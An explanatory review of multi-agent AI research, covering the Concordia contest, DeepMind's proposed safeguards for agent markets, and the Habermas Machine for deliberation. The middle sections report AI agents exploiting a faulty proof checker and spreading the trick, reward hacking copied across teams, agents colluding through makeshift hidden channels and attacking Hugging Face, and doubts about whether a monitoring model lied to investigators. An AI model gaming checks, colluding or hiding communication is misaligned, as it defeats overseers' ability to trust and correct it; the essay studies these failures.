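The contest used Concordia, software that Google DeepMind and Google Research released in 2023. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a tool for simulating groups of people, with a language model playing each person. Another agent, the Game Master, acts as the storyteller does in Dungeons & Dragons. It tells the characters what they can see, decides what happens when they try to do something, and keeps track of facts such as how much money each has.

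A character's whole life story would be too long for the language model to read at every step, so the software stores it as a collection of memories and looks up those that seem relevant. To choose the character's next action, the model then answers three questions that Vezhnevets and colleagues took from the social scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person is the character, and what would such a person do here?

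One of the contest's five settings is a labour dispute. To illustrate the dilemma with made-up figures, suppose four workers earn $100 a day and have ten days of work left. If at least three of them strike on the first day, the boss will raise pay to $130 for the remaining nine days. If all four strike, each earns $1,170, compared with $1,000 if nobody does. But a worker who stays at work while the other three strike gets the first day's pay as well as the raise, and earns $1,270. A worker who strikes alone loses a day's pay, gets no raise, and earns $900.

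The evening before the strike, the Game Master tells a worker called Rosa that the union organiser wants everybody to stay at home tomorrow. The software retrieves Rosa's memories that her rent is due and that her neighbour Tom broke the last strike. The model describes the situation as a test of solidarity and Rosa as loyal but short of money, and predicts that a person like her would want to know Tom's plans first. Rosa's action is then a sentence in English saying that she goes next door to ask him.

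The Game Master decides whether Tom is at home and passes on what Rosa says. The next morning it collects everybody's decisions, counts the strikers, sets the new wage and adjusts each worker's money. If Rosa tries to spend money she doesn't have, it can tell her she can't. Because all of this happens in ordinary language, characters can persuade, bargain, promise and lie, which is hard to do in a game made of coloured squares.

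### What happened in the contest

The contest took place at NeurIPS in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that it had 197 participants and that 25 teams submitted agents. Besides the labour dispute, there were scenarios in which friends chose a pub, fruit merchants haggled over prices, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

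Every team had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (numbers set during training), so richer teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the surrounding program, which controls what the agent stores in memory and how it prompts the model. As in Melting Pot, teams could practise on some scenarios, but the final test used 14 that they hadn't seen, with unfamiliar characters.

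The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest score possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most.

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

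The evidence that agents did badly in most of these settings is stronger than the evidence about why, because with only five settings it's hard to be sure that the skills were responsible. According to the published labels, persuasion was needed in every setting except haggling, and following conventions was needed only in the reality show. An agent that was bad at persuasion would look much like one that was good at haggling, and anything odd about the reality show could be mistaken for a problem with following conventions.

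Smith and colleagues also used a language model to read the agents' code and logs, and compared what the agents were supposed to do with what they did. Some agents got distracted, some acted selfishly, and some lost track of their goals, often because the underlying model was weak. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final test. These participants may have adapted their programs too closely to the situations and characters they knew, much as the prosocial agents in Melting Pot had adapted to their partners.

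These results come from a small 2024 model, and much stronger models are now available. A better model would probably stay on task and might well be more persuasive, so the average score is weak evidence of how today's agents would do. It's less clear whether a better model would be less selfish. The Gathering results suggest it could be either more selfish or less, and in the pricing experiments, newer models still kept prices high.

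### Does a model playing a person behave like one?

Vezhnevets and colleagues think it can, to some extent. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so they should be able to give sensible answers to the three questions. The researchers cite studies in which models reproduced the attitudes of particular groups and, in economics experiments, showed some of the same biases as people.

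One objection is that a model's answer about what a person would do doesn't show how the model will act over time. A model may say that a loyal worker would strike, but the character it plays may not still be on strike a week later, with no money for rent. The contest gives some support to this objection, because agents often failed to stick to the strategies their designers had given them. People are inconsistent too, but there is little reason to expect a small model to be inconsistent in the same way as a tired or frightened person.

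Another objection is that a simulated town in which one model plays every character may have less variety than a real one. Giving the characters different memories and personalities helps, but they still share the model's underlying tendencies. The pricing research suggests this could matter a lot, since collusion weakened when the agents differed. A simulation with too little variety could get the group's behaviour wrong even if every character seemed believable.

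In 2023 the developers wrote that there was no consensus on how to interpret such simulations, and that finding out when the results hold for real people "should be highest priority". They propose ranking the evidence for a simulation from agreement with earlier theory, the weakest, to success in real life, the strongest. How strong the evidence must be depends on how the simulation is used. Weak evidence is enough for a researcher who wants ideas for an experiment with real people, but a government that wants to change a law needs stronger evidence.

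That is a reasonable answer, but most of the work remains, and the contest did little of it. The contest's scale runs between theoretical limits, so we can't tell from a score of 0.426 whether people would have scored 0.3 or 0.9 in the same situations. Having people play the 14 scenarios would be a simple way to find out.

The objections matter less when the question is how AI agents treat each other. If the agents in a real market are language models, a simulation made of language models is much closer to that market, and it doesn't need to resemble a human one. But the simulated agents still have to resemble the ones companies use, which have tools, instructions from their owners and real money to lose. The agents in Melting Pot had none of these, and they learned any concept of fairness or property only from the rewards, so their scores can't be used to predict how a shopping assistant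 will behave.

Some of these patterns seem to carry over to language models. Agents did well with familiar partners and badly with strangers in Melting Pot in 2021 and, it seems, in the Concordia contest three years later, which used completely different technology. Language models also exhausted simulated fisheries in GovSim and swamped Anthropic's job queue with requests, much as the self-interested agents ruined the orchard. Researchers designed most of these situations to be easy to ruin, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

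Smith and colleagues want more kinds of scenarios and stronger models. Other researchers have since run experiments with as many as 100 language-model agents at once. A more direct check would be to test agents that companies already use in Concordia and see whether their ranking predicts which ones cause trouble for other people's agents in real use.

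## What happens when many language-model agents work, trade or compete together?

Melting Pot and Concordia placed small groups of agents in situations designed to test cooperation. Since 2025, researchers have turned to larger groups of more capable agents that do work such as proving theorems or ordering dinner. Google DeepMind published two theoretical papers on how to keep such groups safe, then an experiment in which some of the 100 agents cheated despite clear instructions not to.

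### Could general intelligence come from a network?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single model from a single company.

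In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent takes the request and sends a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trend, and the first summarises the results.

Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours AGI emerging from a network of agents. They expect businesses to buy cheaper, specialised agents because the best models cost too much for most jobs, and they expect shared protocols to let those agents find and hire each other. The network could gain abilities gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced better software for assigning tasks. Nobody would have set out to build this AGI, so nobody would have tested it before release, and it might have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for groups of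 agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone.

The argument depends on specialised agents staying cheaper or better than a single general one. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to remain slightly cheaper even if the best models fall in price. They also pointed out that no single agent came close to the full range of human skills, and that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Individual models have improved a lot since then, which makes it more likely that one of them will reach that range before a group of agents does. The open network also hardly exists yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that most groups of agents today work for a single operator.

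The case for safeguards holds even if the patchwork doesn't arrive first, because several general models from different companies would also have to deal with each other, and agents well short of general intelligence can already collude on prices or overload a shared system.

### Rules for a market of agents

The safeguards build on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper published three months earlier by many of the same researchers. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be deliberate or accidental, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental and highly permeable one unless people change course. They warn that a crash among AI agents could then spread to the human economy, and they compare this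 to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have caused a sudden collapse in the stock market.

They also see markets as a way to settle disputes between users. If two people want the same hotel room for the same night, their assistants could bid for it in a special currency, and the assistant that gave way would receive a payment to spend on something its user cared about more. If every user started with the same amount, the auction could aim for the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's standard of fairness, under which nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

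Equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable assistant could bid more cleverly with the same money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People who don't have an assistant, or don't want one, would also need some other way to take part.

*Distributional AGI Safety* develops these ideas into four layers of protection. The first consists of ten rules for the market itself.

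| Market rule | How it would work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents trade in a controlled environment, and people check actions that affect the outside world | The flash crash shows the need, but people may not be able to keep up |
| Incentives | Agents earn more for following safety rules and pay for costs they impose on others | Economic theory, especially on pollution taxes |
| Transparency | A tamper-proof log records what each agent did | Existing methods for secure logs |
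| Circuit breakers | Trading slows or stops when signs of trouble pass a threshold | Experience in financial markets |
| Identity | Each agent has an unforgeable ID that leads to its legal owner | Existing cryptography |
| Reputation and trust | Agents build up a record and leave a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave | Research on reputation systems and on detecting price-fixing |
| Smart contracts | Software releases payment only if the work meets the agreed terms | Suited to simple terms; complex work needs an AI judge, which somebody might manipulate |
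| Roles and access | An agent can use only the data and tools that its job requires | Common practice in computer security |
| Environmental safety | Filters catch hidden instructions that attackers plant to hijack agents | Research on such attacks shows the need |
| Limits on runaway growth | Barriers separate parts of the market, with caps on resources and an emergency slowdown | Mostly theoretical |

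The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. An agent must withstand attacks, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, run inside its own sandbox, and have aims that match its users' values. People must be able to examine how it reached its decisions, and it must recognise attempts by other agents to manipulate it. These standards have the most research behind them, but much of that research concerns agents that deal with people. Stopping an agent is harder in a network because, if it has passed parts of its job to other agents, the overseer has to find and stop those too.

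The third layer is monitoring. Software would track signs of trouble in real time, using secret thresholds so that agents couldn't stay just below them. It would also look for clusters of agents that were becoming unusually capable together. The method for finding these clusters comes from research on human social networks and would need adapting because agents can copy themselves or create new agents. Independent human overseers could intervene, testers would keep attacking the market to find weaknesses, and investigators would have tools for tracing a failure to its cause. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds an order of escalation in which AI overseers flag a problem, automated adjudicators freeze the account or transaction, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

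The last layer consists of laws and institutions. Courts could hold a group of agents responsible as a unit, much as they hold a company liable instead of each employee. This layer would also include safety standards, insurance premiums that rise with risk, and limits on how much power and computing any one group could gather. International agreements would prevent safe havens for dangerous agents. The people running the market would also need protection against anyone, including the agents, who tried to take over its controls.

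Nearly all the evidence for this plan comes from other fields or small studies. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed in practice. The earlier paper calls for pilot projects, such as a market of agents that manages a university campus's energy.

They also note that layers work well only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses one problem in ten and the misses are unrelated, only one problem in 10,000 gets through all four. But if every layer relies on the same AI overseer, and an agent can fool it one time in ten, as many as one problem in ten might get through. Several of the proposals use AI systems as judges or monitors, so this is a serious weakness unless those systems differ from each other and from the agents they watch.

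### Agents that shop for people

Microsoft has built a simulated market that can test some of these ideas. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. All the data are invented and concern Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

An agent can search, send a message, propose an order, pay, or check for new messages. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. At first it has no information about which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents have none about the customer's budget or tastes. The agents exchange this information through messages, which should take less effort than having a person phone every local restaurant.

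The best models came close to the best possible outcome, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and their performance fell sharply at larger scale. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

This supports the claim that market rules matter, but it supports some of the proposed rules more than others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding the market with messages. That would hardly affect a business that needed only one quick message to win the order. Reputation scores wouldn't help much either if customers' agents accepted an offer before comparing it with others. It might work better if the market held all offers until a deadline and then delivered them together.

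The agents made worse choices in a larger market, which is also a problem for the patchwork hypothesis, which suggests that a network could become more intelligent as it grows. Newer models may be better at comparing offers, and a better search tool might remove much of the problem, but adding agents doesn't automatically make a group more capable.

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the startup Emergence ran seven identical simulated worlds for 16 days, each with different AI models. The company introduced phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. These are the company's own claims, and because it deliberately created the crises, the results don't show how agents would behave in an ordinary market.

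### A hundred agents and a faulty checker

In September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers published a study of 100 agents that worked together on 71 mathematics problems. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each had its own persona as a mathematician. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, the researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and hadn't set out to test whether they would cheat.

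The agents could post on a public board, send private messages, report problems through a feedback channel, and read a shared library of all accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any agent that tried to get around the checks would receive no credit. Only the automatic checker enforced this rule.

The agents properly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent, prover-theta, got stuck and found a flaw in the checker. The checker didn't fully verify that a proof established the intended statement, so an agent could turn a hard problem into a trivial one and still have its answer accepted. The first false proofs went into the library, where other agents could study the trick, and some agents also shared it in private messages. Twenty-seven minutes after the discovery, the remaining 34 problems all had accepted solutions. The group got solutions accepted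 nearly twice as fast as before, even though the remaining problems presumably included some of the hardest.

Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the agents' behaviour:

| What the agents did | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9 |
| Followed the rules at first, then used the flaw | 5 |
| Blew the whistle | 24 |
| Never became aware of the flaw | 62 |

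Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, or 37% of the 38 that knew about the flaw. The other 62 did not know about it, so they had no chance to choose.

Competition seems to have encouraged the false proofs. The system locked each problem as soon as it accepted a solution, so an agent that cheated could take a problem an honest agent was still working on. Some agents tried to compete honestly, saw false proofs succeed, and came to treat whatever the checker accepted as the real rule.

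Other agents resisted the cheating, though nobody had told them to. Prover-beta lost a difficult problem, found the trick in the library, warned other agents privately, and filed bug reports. It then refused to work until somebody fixed the system. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with its own test, warned everyone on the public board, and left the simulation. Some agents argued that the cheaters should lose their credit, and several proposed a checker that would compare each finished proof with the intended statement.

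The whistleblowers also had no power to enforce anything. They couldn't remove a false proof, block a cheater or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring the feedback channel during the run.

### What can one run show?

The run shows that a current model can cheat when told not to, and that the cheating can spread to other agents faster than people are likely to respond. It doesn't show how often this happens, and a repeat might produce two cheaters or 60. The number of whistleblowers is hard to interpret because an agent that has just lost a problem to a cheater has a competitive reason to complain.

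All 100 agents used the same model, yet some cheated while others organised a boycott. Copies of a model can therefore behave differently when they have different personas and see different things. A tester who examined only one copy could easily have picked one that would never cheat.

The run also bears on DeepMind's proposed market rules. The shared library made the agents' work transparent, which helped whistleblowers find the false proofs, but other agents also learned the trick from it. The failure was in the checker, which, like a smart contract, automatically decided whether work met the terms. The run had no circuit breaker to stop it when the pace of solutions suddenly rose.

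Controlled experiments give a better idea of why cheating spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on coding problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents could submit honest code or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test.

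Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in many of the experiments, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% if it showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting the cheat made other agents less likely to cheat, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them in the record cheated.

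Warnings from honest agents worked well in some conditions. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two. But when a cheat was labelled as accepted by the system, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. DeepMind's whistleblowers were in the harder position, because every false proof in the library had already passed the checker. Correcting the record afterwards may not have been enough either. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

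Other groups of agents may not behave the same way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the task. The experimenters also planted the first cheat in most cases, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

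### Should agents be able to talk freely?

The DeepMind researchers, quoted in The Indian Express, argue that agents without legitimate channels for communicating will create hidden ones, and that developers should offer channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored". They also recommend rules that the agents help to choose, and penalties that increase with repeated or serious violations.

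The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why hidden channels are a concern. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity problems the company had given them, some of which were impossible. They divided the work through makeshift message boards and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as part of the effort. OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit, to investigate. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes evidence from METR's report that some agents sacrificed their own results for the group's. The three investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

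The incident shows that agents can build their own channels, but it doesn't show that they would have behaved better with official ones. DeepMind's agents had official channels, and some used them to spread the trick. The study also had no comparison group without channels. Even with a public board, the warnings never reached 62 agents, most of the group, and those agents never learned about the flaw.

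Vaid's results support giving agents somewhere to post warnings. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. The results also suggest that cheating spreads most effectively through accepted work, so a sensible design might let agents send warnings immediately but add work to the shared library only after a second, different check. Monitoring is probably the most important part of DeepMind's recommendation. If a person had read the first few bug reports and paused the run, the cheating could have ended early without changing the agents.

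### Ten million dollars for outside research

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that manages the call; the Cooperative AI Foundation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities:

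- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents gain abilities, become unstable or fail
- stress tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, build reputations and make commitments
- ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do as a group

Researchers could apply for grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 or from $300,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The fund could cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Applicants had to show that commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem they proposed to study. Applications closed in August, and the partners planned to announce awards in autumn 2026.

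One can see the call as a new commitment. Google DeepMind writes that it spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and the call's priorities closely follow gaps its own researchers had identified. The Cooperative AI Foundation names *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of three papers that inspired the call. Recipients also normally keep the intellectual property from their work.

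A less generous reading is that Google DeepMind is paying others to do research it considers urgent but doesn't want to make a large part of its own programme. It justifies the call by arguing that no lab can solve the problem alone, although that applies less to groups of a lab's own agents. Ten million dollars from five backers is also a modest sum for a problem they expect to involve millions of agents. Schmidt Sciences pays its awards a year at a time, and later payments depend on progress.

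DeepMind's own researchers published the 100-agent study less than three months after the call opened, so the call seems to add to the lab's work on the subject rather than replace it.

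## Can AI help people who disagree find statements they will endorse?

Google DeepMind has also tried to help groups of people cooperate. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system helps a group discuss an issue and find statements that its members can endorse. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

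Some countries use citizens' assemblies, in which a small, representative group of the public discusses a policy. Assemblies are slow and expensive, few people can take part, and some members are heard more than others. The Habermas Machine works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept, so the participants never speak to each other.

### From five opinions to one statement

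A round on one question takes about 15 minutes and works like this:

1. Up to five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several statements for the group, four of them in one experiment according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).
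5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately criticises the favourite. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank these too.
7. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The drafting model was trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the predicting model on how those participants ranked statements.

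The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. Suppose three people are discussing the voting age. Draft A would lower it to 16 for all elections, draft B would keep it at 18, and draft C would try 16 in local elections first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | A | C | B |
| Tariq | B | C | A |
| Len | C | A | B |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. But Tariq and Len both prefer C to A, and Joan and Len both prefer C to B, so C beats each of the others 2–1 and wins.

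Sometimes drafts beat each other in a circle. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5–2, B to C by 5–2, and C to A by 4–3. The Schulze method compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. A's chain to C runs through B and has five votes at each step, while C's win over A has only four, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because B's only chain to A includes that same four-vote win. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful here because a language model could easily write the same compromise several times.

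In step 4, however, nobody has voted yet. If the second model misjudges Len, the system may discard a draft he would have liked without showing it to him. Tessler and colleagues found that this simulated election increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system, so the accuracy of the predictions matters a lot.

### Did people prefer it to a human mediator?

Participants had a modest preference for the AI's statements over those of human mediators. The comparison involved 439 of the experiments' 5,734 participants, divided into 75 groups. One person in each group received training as a mediator and was promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. The other group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

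The human mediators weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against the humans' 105, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's clearest practical advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the humans took several minutes.

A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The paper's summary also claims that outside judges rated them higher for "perceived fairness", but the evidence is mixed. The raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely to reflect their writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

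Participants preferred the statement revised in response to criticisms over the original in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the experiment. To test whether people simply like a text more after working on it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, all of whom wrote criticisms. The groups ranked statements higher when the machine was given the criticisms than when it wasn't.

### Who changed their minds?

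Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their positions before and after the session, and measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one extra person joining the majority in every five such groups. In one of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

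Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement didn't change, so reading what others think doesn't seem to be enough to bring people closer. But groups also converged in rounds where they had preferred the human mediator's statement. The convergence may therefore come from mediation, whether an AI or a human does it.

Minority opinions had more than proportional weight in the revised group statements. Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning, and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers think the first statement tends to suit the majority, so the minority criticises it and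 the revision moves towards the minority's view.

People's own positions tended to move the other way, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A dissenter could therefore get a more favourable statement even as fewer people shared their view. The measure of weight is also rough, because a text's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed.

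### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the system on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

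The main results held up, with similar levels of endorsement and a similar rise in agreement. On five of the nine questions, opinion also moved in a consistent direction across groups:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence for a real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
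| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that could have been chance. These analyses were exploratory, so the smaller shifts need to be replicated. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually include. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't teach participants about the subject and relies on them already knowing it. Tessler and colleagues admit that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

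### Earlier experiments, and asking the public about AI

The Habermas Machine grew out of a 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind, which also drafted statements and predicted how much each person would like them, but combined predicted scores instead of rankings. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Bakker's team tried several ways of combining the scores, from counting everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. Combining scores means assuming that one person's strong dislike is comparable with another's, and it lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems but discard information about who cares most.

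In another DeepMind project from 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to divide money in a way that people would vote for. Four players received unequal sums and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before the players got it back. The system learned how to divide the fund from simulated players. Real players then tried its method and a rival one, and most voted for the AI's. It partly made up for the unequal starting sums and gave little to players who had contributed little. The players were judging payments they had received, which is a firmer basis for a vote than liking a written statement. But training a system to win majority votes does not in itself protect the people who are outvoted.

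Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked the public how AI models should behave. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then trained one model on this list and another on the company's own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in a 2024 paper that the publicly guided model showed less social bias than the other and was about as capable. The model remained an experiment, but Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the project for its Claude 3 models.

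In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. The grants paid for prototypes and didn't commit OpenAI to following what the public decided. The company then set up a small team to continue the work, and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people and made some changes to its written rules for model behaviour. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They think the projects shared unstated assumptions, and suggest that better forms of participation might come from outside the tech industry.

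In both programmes, the company decided what to do with the answers, and a survey gives people less say than a vote would. The public had more influence over Anthropic's experimental model than over any product.

### Is agreement on a text worth having?

Two people can endorse the same paragraph for different reasons, or because it is too vague to object to. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, even if the system works perfectly.

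Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't require everyone to hold the same view. A statement can record where a group agrees and where it still differs, and members can accept it because they consider the process fair. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, which is some evidence of understanding, but asking each person to explain an opponent's reasons would be a better test. The 2026 paper also concedes that the same method might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups.

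A mediator can also steer a group's views. Four of the five shifts in the virtual assembly were towards positions usually associated with the left, and researchers have found political leanings in language models. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. The estimate was positive but uncertain, so a small effect is still possible. The test also wouldn't detect whether a statement influenced people by leaving out a good argument.

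Palomo Hernández, another critic in the same summary, argues that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. This is clearly true, but human procedures contain such assumptions too. Tessler and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that an explicit voting rule at least makes one of these choices visible and adjustable. They suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct any mistakes. They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that participants may learn to manipulate the result by misstating their views. Both problems would be hard to notice from a popular final statement alone.

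The participants also never meet. Privacy can make people more candid and reduce social pressure, but it also removes most chances to build trust, which people may need when they have to carry out a decision together. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The 2026 paper replies that small meetings exclude nearly everyone the decision affects. That is a good argument for using the machine to consult thousands of people, but a much weaker one for using it in a dispute among five neighbours.

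The company also chose the questions. DeepMind's researchers wrote 175, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those that seemed nonsensical, uncontroversial or likely to provoke offensive comments. The assembly's nine questions came from topics that earlier participants had rated as important, which gave the public some say. Still, whoever decides to ask whether the prison population should fall, rather than how to reduce crime, shapes the answer. A public body could set its own questions, and the 2026 paper notes that one could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots, though the body would then depend on the company that supplied the chatbot.

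### What has happened outside the experiments?

No public body appears to have published a trial of the Habermas Machine, but governments use other AI tools to consult the public. The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, studied 50 cases in 22 countries. According to Newsaktuell's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), the most common uses include sorting large numbers of comments, answering questions and translating. In Cambridge in the UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation through Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote on short statements. These tools mostly help officials understand what people have said, and don't write a compromise for the public to endorse.

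The think tank Demos ran a trial closer to real deliberation, called Waves, with Camden council in London. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that over 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most to them in adult social care. A randomly selected group of 41 then discussed the subject in three online sessions, partly by video and partly by audio alone. Feedback was very positive, but several participants would have preferred to see each other throughout, and Demos concluded that video was essential for building relationships. This supports the worry about people who never meet, although the evidence is the organiser's own account of one trial.

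It may also be difficult to get people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show them what such a system produces, so it measured first impressions. These still matter for a public consultation, because the group will be less representative if sceptics stay away.

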